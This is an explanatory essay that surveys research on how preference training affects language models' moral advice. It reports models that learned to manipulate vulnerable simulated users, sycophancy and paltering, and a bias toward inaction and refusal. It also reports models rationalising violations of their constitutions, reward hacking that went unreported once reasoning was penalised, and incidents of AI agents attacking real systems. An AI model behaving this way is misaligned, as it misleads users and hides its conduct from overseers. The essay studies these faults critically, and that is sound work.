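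They also looked for misleading styles of speech. In the shop, empty rhetoric, meaning fluent language with little content, increased by 39.8%. Paltering, which uses literally true statements to mislead, increased by 57.8%. Both increased much less in other settings, for example by 6.1% and 4.1% on a set of political questions.

The harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, while empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well customers chose. If moral advice followed the same pattern, an answer about the diary that states only true things but leaves out the teenager's side would be more harmful than one padded with empty rhetoric. These measurements are less reliable than those for false product claims, which the researchers could check against the product information. Another model labelled the paltering and empty rhetoric, and when people labelled the same kinds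 of speech, they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues let the simulated customer see the outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, and satisfaction and actual benefit then rose together. This suits shopping, where the customer soon learns whether the television has the right resolution. But a parent who reads the diary may learn that the teenager is safe, or furious, without learning whether it was wrong to read it.

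Training on users' feedback can also produce behaviour that doesn't show up in average results. Williams and Carroll (2024) again used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. A developer who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

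### Training to change minds

A reader can approve of an argument without being persuaded by it, or be persuaded reluctantly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

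The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method doesn't change the model, so it tests the effect of selecting persuasive replies, not what a model would learn from being trained on them. With two openly available Llama models, selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, the persuasion gain was smaller, about 0.6 points on average.

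A larger difference appeared between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether preference training caused the difference.

The more persuasive conversations tended to contain more checkable claims of any kind, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When told to concentrate on information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one Llama model to make up information. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Falsehood itself therefore did not seem to persuade people, and inaccuracy appears to have spread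 as a by-product, which the covariance theorem allows for any trait that accompanies a high score.

Models told to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. A model rewarded for changing minds about the diary might therefore make many claims about teenage safety, some of them false, and say little about whether a parent has the right to look.

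## What do people reward when they rate moral arguments?

Readers often rate a language model's moral arguments as highly as a person's, and sometimes higher. They may do so because the writing is polished, because they like the conclusions, or because the arguments are better. Few experiments cleanly separate these explanations.

### Why did readers prefer GPT-4 to students?

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, collected short explanations of why ten actions were or were not wrong. Five of the actions were moral transgressions, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each action, the researchers chose the best explanation from those written by 68 undergraduates and paired it with the first one that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced. A representative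 sample of 299 US adults compared the pairs, and 286 of them passed the researchers' checks. The researchers had not told them that a computer wrote half of the explanations, and only seven guessed it.

Participants compared ten pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-4 and one from a student. For each of ten qualities, they chose one answer or neither. On intelligence, they chose GPT-4's answer in about three more pairs than the student's. GPT-4's lead was 2.4 pairs on rationality, 2.1 on which answer participants agreed with, 1.5 on trustworthiness and a little over one on virtue and fairness. It had no lead on compassion.

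A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this result to style. The scores partly support this explanation, because GPT-4 did best on intelligence and rationality, which readers can easily infer from educated prose. Its answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324, even though the researchers had limited the length. When participants later learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, most could tell which. About 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and about as many said they differed in length.

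But the answers differed in substance too. In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student's reasons for condemning him are that he hurt an innocent man and robbed "a hard-working person", although the scenario includes no injury and no information about the victim's job. GPT-4's reasons are that he threatened the passer-by's life and violated his right to safety, which follow more directly from the facts. A participant who preferred GPT-4's answer may have recognised the better argument. Aharoni and colleagues also point out that style and content are hard to separate, since people use a writer's choice of words to work out what the writer means.

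One way to test the style explanation is to make the model's writing worse. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tried this in *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind co-authored. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003. Each answer contained a yes-or-no verdict and a justification. New participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification.

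Participants correctly identified the source 64% of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. They agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes. On "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' answers, although the difference was statistically significant only for davinci-003.

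The researchers then had another GPT-3.5 model shorten davinci-002's answers and add typos. Participants no longer favoured the model on personal dilemmas, which suggests that style had helped it. But davinci-002's lead had not been significant before the rewriting, and shortening the answers may have removed some of their reasons. Garcia and colleagues also found that length and typos affected guesses about the source but did not predict agreement.

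The verdicts may have mattered more. Davinci-003 was less likely than people to endorse sacrificing someone in a personal dilemma. Participants tended to agree with justifications that used the word "murder" and to disagree with those that used words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in cost-benefit reasoning. Since the agreement score combined the verdict with the justification, davinci-003 could have gained its lead by rejecting such sacrifices more often, regardless of how well it argued.

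Overall, participants also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever actually wrote them. This bias probably matters less in preference training, because the judges know that a model wrote every answer, but it could still favor whichever answer sounds more human.

### Advice from GPT-4 and from a professional ethicist

Because undergraduates are not a very demanding standard for moral reasoning, two groups of researchers compared models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

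Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but saw no significant difference in nuance. Maximilian Maier, a researcher at University College London, called GPT-4o's lead slight in an interview for Dolan's (2025) *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of the lead but not all.

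GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of Appiah's answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the period covered by the training data at least partly overlapped with the publication dates of the columns in Dillion's study. Their own study used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested.

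They also tried to remove the difference in style. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing and told it to write in the same way, and adjusted the instructions until its advice had a similar length and layout. Some participants rated one piece of advice per dilemma for usefulness on a seven-point scale, while others read both and chose the more useful. None of them knew who had written what. The working paper on this experiment, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), gives the results for each group:

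| Group | Appiah's average rating | GPT-4's average rating | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

The ratings were nearly equal. Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant, but the expert panel was small and made 110 choices. GPT-4o beat Appiah in Dillion's study, whereas GPT-4, writing in a style like his, only matched him on ratings. This difference would be expected if style had helped GPT-4o, but the two studies also used different models, dilemmas and questions, so style may not be the reason. Imitating Appiah also gives a model the manner of an accomplished writer. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

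In one of the dilemmas, a man receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund that his spouse of ten years knows nothing about. When they met, he said he was a consultant. GPT-4's reply sensibly favours telling the spouse, because the secret has denied them an informed choice about how hard to work. It also praises the man's growing honesty and assures him that his spouse's love is "based on who you are as a person". His letter contains no evidence of how the spouse will feel on finding out. The reply refers several times to information he withheld but never mentions the job he made up. A reader could find this advice useful and comforting without noticing that omission, even with the letter in front of them.

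Readers may also reward clear directions, not just comfort. In a follow-up experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, and showed other groups the actual advice. Reading the advice generally made the AI more popular, but on four dilemmas it made the AI less popular. On those four, the human expert, Appiah, had given clear directions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The four dilemmas were also less emotional than most, so the researchers offer this only as a possible pattern.

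In the same experiment, participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when they did not know who had written each piece and 46.8% of the time when they did. The advice was identical in both conditions, so naming the authors was alone responsible for the drop of about seven percentage points.

In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, Terwiesch recalls that Appiah attributed the Wharton results to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training. The second part of this explanation concerns the substance of the advice, since a model that has learned what most people think can give advice that most people find acceptable, even if it writes no better than Appiah.

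Averaging the ratings gives such advice a further advantage. Terwiesch and Meincke compare a single piece of advice that everyone rates 5 out of 7 with a pair of opinions rated 1 and 7. The pair averages only 4, but it might help more, since the person asking can ignore the bad opinion and learn from the good one. Preference training similarly tends to favor advice that most people find acceptable when developers combine many people's judgments into one reward. An unusual argument about the teenager's diary might be what one parent needs to hear, but it will get a low reward if most raters find it strange.

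### Do readers check the reasons?

A person can accept moral advice because the reasons seem good or simply because the adviser seems reliable. Philosophers call the second deference. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested which one occurs when people take advice from a language model. Their dilemmas were everyday choices between one's own interests and other people's, like whether to take the last slice of pizza.

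In the first of three experiments, participants read the same kind of advice under different labels. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found the two equally persuasive. In the second, participants interacted with a model that had previously given them either appropriate or irrelevant advice, and its record did not affect how much it persuaded them. In the third, the model gave good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

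Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge responses one at a time and accept any that seem good enough. If raters in preference training did the same, the reward would discourage absurd arguments but do little to favour sound arguments over merely plausible ones. Such raters would probably accept the earlier diary argument, that responsible people gather all the information they can.

Rating an argument differs from taking advice, however. Someone who receives a single recommendation may agree with it before reaching the reasons. A rater who compares two arguments for the same verdict has to find some difference between them, which might be the quality of their reasons. Aharoni's participants distinguished between answers that condemned the same robbery, although the experiment cannot show whether they were responding to the reasons or the prose.

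### What can a high rating prove?

Some doubts about these studies apply to any survey of readers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating the average judgment of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. A rater in a hurry might reject an answer that Appiah had considered at length. Terwiesch says in the same article that persuasive skill is hard to separate from good advice, because a persuasive adviser can convince people that the advice is good.

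Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that GPT-4's strong ratings might be a direct result of preference training that rewarded agreeable answers and discouraged controversial ones. If so, a survey of readers partly measures how well that training worked.

A simple calculation shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose that half of all moral advisers are reliable, meaning that their arguments are usually sound, and half are not. Let r be the share of reliable advisers who earn high ratings, and u the share of unreliable ones who do. The probability that a highly rated adviser is reliable is then

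r / (r + u).

Suppose half of all advisers are reliable, and readers give high ratings to 80% of the reliable ones and 40% of the unreliable ones. An adviser with a high rating then has a 67% chance of being reliable. If both kinds of adviser had trained on the preferences of similar readers, so that 95% of the reliable ones and 90% of the unreliable ones earned high ratings, that chance would be only 51%. The readers may be just as thoughtful as before, but their ratings now barely help anyone tell the two kinds of adviser apart.

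These numbers are invented, but they also show why it would be a mistake to distrust a model because it gets high ratings. A high rating would be evidence against an adviser only if unreliable advisers earned high ratings more often than reliable ones, and none of the studies of moral advice shows that. Preference training can also make a model better at the things raters reward. InstructGPT made up less information after its training, and a model might similarly learn to notice the people a selfish plan would hurt, because raters appreciate that.

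Newspaper columnists need approval too, and an editor would eventually replace one whom readers disliked. But training adjusts a model's way of thinking after every answer, which readers don't do to a columnist. Columnists have also usually learned to reason about ethics before they start writing for those readers.

Terwiesch and Meincke propose testing models that have had no RLHF. If these models' advice were just as popular, agreeableness training could not be the explanation. If it were less popular, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that has only learned to predict text may ramble or fail to answer the question. A better test would check whether RLHF increases the frequency of a fault that raters cannot easily see.

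### Whose side should the answer take?

The other selection pressure comes from the verdict itself. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after researchers control for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest that raters may choose the answer that seems more supportive of the user, whatever they think themselves, or may favor the answer because they share the user's belief.

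These two habits would train models to answer moral questions differently. Suppose a parent asks whether it is all right to read the diary, and a teenager asks in a separate conversation whether the parent was wrong to read it. Raters who like supportive answers will reward a model for siding with the parent in the first conversation and the teenager in the second. If the raters are mostly worried parents who reward agreement with themselves, they will train it to side with the parent in both. Only the first model is sycophantic towards whoever is asking, but neither has learned to weigh the parent's interests against the teenager's.

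Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy if the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because the rater and the user then have the same opinion. Chatbot Arena collects its comparisons this way, and so does any app that asks users to rate replies to their own questions. Independent raters would weaken the connection between the user's opinion and the rating, although they could still prefer supportive answers.

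To measure the bias, they consider every pairing of an answer that endorses the user's view with one that corrects it. If p is the probability that judges prefer the endorsement, the bias for a given prompt is

B = average of ln(p / (1 − p)).

B is zero when there is no bias and positive when there is a tendency to prefer endorsement. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the judges' preferences fit the usual scoring formula, B is positive exactly when endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections.

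They analyse false beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to the diary. Suppose judges prefer the answer that supports the person asking in 70% of comparisons, whether that person is the parent or the teenager. B is then about 0.85 in both cases. If all supportive answers share one reward and all critical answers share another, the gap between the two rewards is also about 0.85. Under the idealised formula from earlier, with β = 1, a model that supported each person half the time before training would do so 70% of the time afterwards. Collecting equal numbers of questions from parents and teenagers would not prevent this. Shapira and colleagues note that the bias can be positive for people on opposite sides of the same topic, so a reward model can learn that agreement is good from a dataset that represents both.

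As before, training changes a settled view less. With the same gap in reward, a model that sided with the parent 5% of the time before training would do so only about 11% of the time afterward. A model is likely to start out undecided on contested moral questions, so a preference for agreement can move it furthest on those.

In the factual tests described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured endorsing the user's mistake on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The rate was similar across several reward models and sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure. They also found that a model trained by imitation endorsed users' mistakes less often than a version that had gone through reinforcement learning.

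So the reward models still favoured the correction on most questions. A rater who knows the right answer to a factual question has more reason to resist flattery than one who has no firm view about the diary. The gaps could therefore be larger on moral questions, which these measurements do not cover.

Shapira and colleagues count agreement as a failure only when the user's belief is false, which makes moral sycophancy harder to measure. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by presenting the same dispute to the model from both sides. If the model tells a parent that reading their teenager's diary was fine and tells the teenager that it was wrong, at least one verdict is mistaken, and researchers don't need to know which. Both versions must contain the same facts, because different verdicts could be justified if the parent mentions signs of self-harm and the teenager leaves them out.

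In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term signs of what users preferred. This fits their theory, but a company's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one part of the training at a time.

Short-term feedback is especially one-sided in moral disputes. The parent who asks about the diary can give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds, but the teenager, who has at least as much at stake, never sees it.

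### The same dilemma in different words

Some faults in moral advice don't depend on which side anyone takes. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) looked for such faults by rewording a dilemma. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you should stay on it. Answering no to both is inconsistent because you have to do one or the other.

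The researchers compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine were choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. This preference is called omission bias. The models also tended to answer no however the researchers worded the question, which people did not, so rewording a question could reverse a model's recommendation. Both biases appeared again in a second experiment with carefully matched wordings, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

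In a fourth experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The pretrained version did not show the biases, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. So fine-tuning does not always produce these biases, and something about training the chatbot probably caused them.

This experiment is better evidence about causes than any of the surveys of readers, because it compares versions of the same model. But chatbot training uses examples to imitate as well as preferences, and comparing the finished versions cannot show which caused a difference between them. A habit of saying no, for example, might come from rewards for refusing harmful requests or from the examples the model learned to imitate before anyone compared its answers. The experiment also covered only one family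 of models.

Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses is not enough to find such biases. In the roommate example, a rater who sees only the first question may find it reasonable to stay on the call, and one who sees only the second may be glad to read that helping a friend comes first, so both answers can earn a high score. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers, which ordinary preference training never requires a rater to do.

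Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that format changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" can also alter a model's moral judgments. They conclude that several earlier claims about models' moral views do not hold up. This sensitivity is a problem for any study that asks each question in one form and treats the answer as the model's opinion. Cheung and colleagues' study is less affected because it was designed to measure how answers change between equivalent questions.

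Some models advise action more often than others. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Across 1,000 requests, o1-mini advised pulling the lever in the trolley problem 99.2% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 41.5% of the time. In the footbridge problem, o1-mini advised pushing the man in 40.1% of its answers, and GPT-4o never did. Answering yes meant acting in both questions, so the figures cannot show whether o1-mini was more willing to act or just more willing to say yes.

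All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed the models and their training since then. The results show that chatbot training can introduce hidden inconsistencies into moral advice, but not how common they are in current assistants. Developers could try to remove them by giving a model both wordings of each dilemma and rewarding it for answering consistently. This wouldn't require a set of correct answers, but a model could also earn the reward by being consistently wrong.

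## Do trained models argue for what training has already taught them to do?

A developer who notices that a model nearly always sides with parents might add a principle to its instructions, such as respecting a teenager's privacy. After reasoning about that principle, the model might change its verdict, or it might decide that a diary left on a desk isn't really private and still side with the parent. In experiments on small models, the second outcome became more common the longer training had rewarded the answer that the principles ruled out.

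### Biased reasoning can be reported accurately

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology. It means arguing towards a conclusion one is already inclined to reach, for example by dwelling on the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. A model can do this without wanting anything if training has made one answer very probable before the reasoning starts.

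Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. Howe and Carroll treat it as a separate matter. If a model thinks almost entirely about the teenager's safety, dismisses privacy in half a sentence and accurately writes all of this down, its reasoning is faithful but biased. If it writes a fair assessment of both sides when the user's tone actually determined the answer, its reasoning is balanced but unfaithful. So proof that a model's reasoning is an accurate record would not show that the reasoning is good.

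Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use the term differently, applying it to a model that switches its answer to match a hint in the prompt, then defends the new answer as if it would have given it anyway. This overlaps with unfaithfulness, because the reasoning leaves out the hint. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and found that the models' internal activity predicted a switch with good accuracy before the models had written any reasoning, so in those cases the inclination came before the argument. Hints also changed answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems. Mirtaheri and Belkin connect this to how open-ended the commonsense questions are, and most moral questions are at least as open-ended.

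### Rewarded one way, instructed the other

Howe and Carroll studied what happens to a model's reasoning when its instructions conflict with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five separate settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Two offered a choice between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble that might turn out better or worse. One of those rewarded the model for recommending the safe option, and the other for recommending the gamble. The last two offered a choice between a benefit now and a larger one later, and again each rewarded a different choice.

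The model wrote 16 responses to each training prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. Another copy of Llama scored the responses to harmful requests. In the other settings, a fixed rule gave 1 point for the favoured recommendation and none for anything else. Training made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Models usually reached the maximum reward within ten passes through about 230 prompts.

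The researchers then tested each model with a constitution that demanded the opposite of what it had been trained to do. The model trained to be cautious, for example, received principles that favoured taking risks. As training progressed, all five models followed their constitutions less. They still discussed the principles in their reasoning, but misread them or played them down. One model, told to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate one. It misinterpreted a principle about being helpful and dismissed the larger benefit, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Another model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

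These models claimed to be applying their constitution's principles while recommending what those principles ruled out. A model that openly rejected its constitution would be disobedient, but its reasoning might be straightforward.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). It received the constitution, the user's question, the reasoning and a description of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One author then rated 50 examples on the same scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5.

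By this measure, motivated reasoning increased during training in all five settings, and fully genuine reasoning declined roughly in step with obedience to the constitution. This would be expected if the models were producing arguments to justify violating the principles, but the scoring method could also explain it. The scoring model could detect when the reasoning was heading for a violation. If it rated reasoning as motivated simply because it led to a violation, its scores would have risen as obedience fell, even if the arguments had got no worse. A human rater with the same material could make the same mistake, and all 50 examples came from a single setting.

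The comparison between caution and risk gives stronger evidence that models argue for what they were trained to do. Both models began as the same Llama model and learned from the same kind of question, but one was rewarded for caution and the other for taking risks. After training, each found reasons for the choice it had been rewarded for, even under a constitution that favoured the opposite. The gamble had the higher expected value in some questions and the lower in others, so anyone who weighed the options on their merits would have recommended each of them some of the time, but the direction of its reward decided which side each model argued for.

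The wording of the test probably made the effect look tidier than it would be in ordinary use. In the four settings without harmful requests, the main prompt asked the model what it believed the correct response was before having it work through the principles. People tend to defend an opinion they have just stated. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote its whole answer with the constitution already in view, so it could have adjusted its opening statement to fit. It could have, but asking for an opinion first still encourages the model to defend it. When they dropped the opening question and told the models to follow the constitution rigorously, the models obeyed more often on average. Obedience still declined with training in most settings, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. This second prompt is the better guide to how a model would behave with a constitution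 in its normal instructions.

The constitutions appeared only in the tests, so training never rewarded a model for twisting a principle. Training did not score the reasoning directly either, although reinforcement still favoured reasoning that led to the rewarded answer. When a test required the model to discuss principles that supported a different answer, the model twisted those principles to fit the answer it had been trained to give.

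Models may argue for what they were trained to do even without reinforcement. Howe and Carroll describe earlier work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained models to imitate harmful answers, using examples that contained no reasoning, and found that the models later played down the dangers in their reasoning. A strong inclination towards an answer therefore seems able to distort a model's reasoning even when training doesn't reward the distortion. Preference training is just one way to create such an inclination.

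The arguments could also convince another model. A small model that checked the answers sometimes approved a violation after reading the reasoning, even though it had caught the same violation without the reasoning.

### When the model has learned the rules

Llama received its constitution only at test time, as one more instruction. Developers now often train a model on its constitution, hoping that training will make it hold to the principles more firmly than an instruction would. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether the effects of this "character training" survive when the model is later rewarded for breaking the rules.

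The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, and wrote a constitution with five rules. Three serious rules told the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two told it to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses. The original model had neither preference, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

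The character training had three stages. Each model first learned from invented documents that described the rules. Then, without seeing the constitution, it learned to imitate answers that the original model had given while shown the constitution. Finally, a judging model rewarded answers that complied with the rules. By the end, the models almost always picked the listed cheeses and the American companies.

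Khursheed and colleagues then reversed the incentive. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that came in a particular form, while still penalising harmful answers to ordinary requests. The original model's rate of harmful answers to requests in that form rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they nearly matched the original model. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm took about as long to change as the other character-trained models, so that rule does not seem to have caused the delay.

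The models differed much more in their reasoning. The character-trained models argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reward. One character-trained model conceded that a request concerned a crime but pointed out that it did not involve violence. The original model often offered no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary problem.

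Both kinds of model ended up giving harmful answers about equally often, so the models that argued more were no more restrained. The reward had fixed the conclusion just as firmly for the original model, so it would be wrong to infer that character training had made the others more biased. Learning the constitution's rules seems to have given the character-trained models more to explain away. If the same holds for moral advice, a model that knows a lot about privacy and consent might defend the parent who reads the diary more elaborately than a model that knows little about either, and be no more likely to tell the parent to stop.

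Colognese and Ward (2026) found a similar pattern with a different rule. They trained models to have characters that approved of cheating, opposed it or were neutral, and then rewarded cheating, according to Khursheed and colleagues. The anti-cheating models that still learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their cheating out of their reasoning. Biased reasoning and incomplete reporting increased together here, though either can occur without the other.

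Character training still had some benefit. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for harmful answers, the original model lied more than before in honesty tests, while the character-trained models lied barely more. In a second experiment, they rewarded models in programming tasks where cheating was possible. The character-trained models learned to cheat at programming, but on written tasks unlike those in training they cheated about half as often as the original model. The models departed from their learned principles mainly where the reward conflicted with them, although the reward for harmful answers also led every model to take more harmful actions in a simulated workplace test.

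### Does it help to explain the rules?

A rule may be easier for a model to reinterpret if the model doesn't understand its purpose. Someone who knows only that teenagers' diaries are private might decide that the rule doesn't cover an unlocked diary. That conclusion is harder to draw if they also know the reason for the rule, which is that teenagers need somewhere to work out their thoughts without anyone else reading them.

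Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this idea. Khursheed and colleagues report that Li's team compared a document of bare rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. The explanations reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them.

Khursheed and colleagues tried something similar with three constitutions. The first stated the rules without a reason, the second said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from the one about favouring America. After being rewarded for harmful answers, models trained on each constitution argued about equally often, and in much the same way, that the rule against harm did not apply.

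The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues tested their models without any further training that rewarded breaking the rules. An explanation might help a model interpret a rule sensibly when nothing favours a particular reading, but fail once the model has been rewarded for thousands of answers that favour one. If so, understanding the purpose of privacy would help a model that had not settled on a verdict about the diary, but do little for one already trained to side with the parent.

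The quality of the explanation could also matter. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which is an odd reason because it doesn't mention the person who would be hurt. A model that had learned to connect the rule with the people it protects might have been less likely to use "not violent" as an excuse. Khursheed and colleagues accept that their finding may depend on the constitutions they chose. They also ran character training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

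### Putting the reward on the reasoning itself

Penalising biased reasoning where it is visible can go wrong, as a training run at Google shows. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to collect the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well as its work.

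*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

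Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. The silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the open ones would have fallen only slightly.

The same thing could happen to moral arguments. If a developer penalised every claim that a rule didn't apply, the model might learn to stop making the claim and give the forbidden answer anyway. Its reasoning would look better, but the developer would learn less from it. For this reason, Howe and Carroll warn against rewarding or penalising the trustworthiness of reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues also kept their judge from scoring the reasoning during character training, and their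 models' excuses remained visible.

A developer could reward good moral reasoning instead of penalising bad reasoning. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models on a repeated game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In one version, a judging model scored the reasoning for its quality, its consistency with duties and whether it supported the action taken. In another, morally good actions were rewarded directly.

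In a 27-billion-parameter model, the two rewards had similar effects. Both versions chose slightly more ethical options than the untrained model in 30 short stories about topics such as corruption and loyalty. But on ETHICS, an established set of moral questions with agreed answers, both scored 66.5%, down from 78% for the untrained model. Rewarding the reasoning therefore did not make the model's moral judgments more accurate in general.

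There is only weak evidence for Singh's suggestion that a much smaller model learned from this kind of reward to talk ethically without acting ethically. The judge gave the small model's reasoning almost the same score every time, so training on those scores could do little to reinforce either moral language or moral behaviour. Unless the training algorithm magnified the tiny differences between scores, something else must have produced the ethical talk.

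The broader concern holds without that case. Singh points out that a model can satisfy such a judge with length, hedging or the names of ethical theories without changing its choices. The model might also drift towards the judge's moral opinions, and the experiment could not reveal this because Singh had not compared the judge with human raters.

### How far do these results extend?

Howe and Carroll used one model with 8 billion parameters, ran each experiment once and tested it on about 60 questions per setting. Khursheed and colleagues used one model with 20 billion parameters. Today's leading assistants are far more capable, so they might detect that an excuse doesn't work, or they might produce one that is harder to fault. Howe and Carroll take the second possibility seriously because people can still catch the bad arguments of small models but may not always be able to catch those of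 larger ones.

Signs of the same behaviour have appeared outside these experiments. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated. They suggest that rewards which conflict with a model's principles might be one cause of such incidents, but nobody has traced this one to the model's training, as a controlled experiment could. However, capable models do not always rationalise when they break rules. Khursheed and colleagues also mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company's servers without offering an excuse, even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds.

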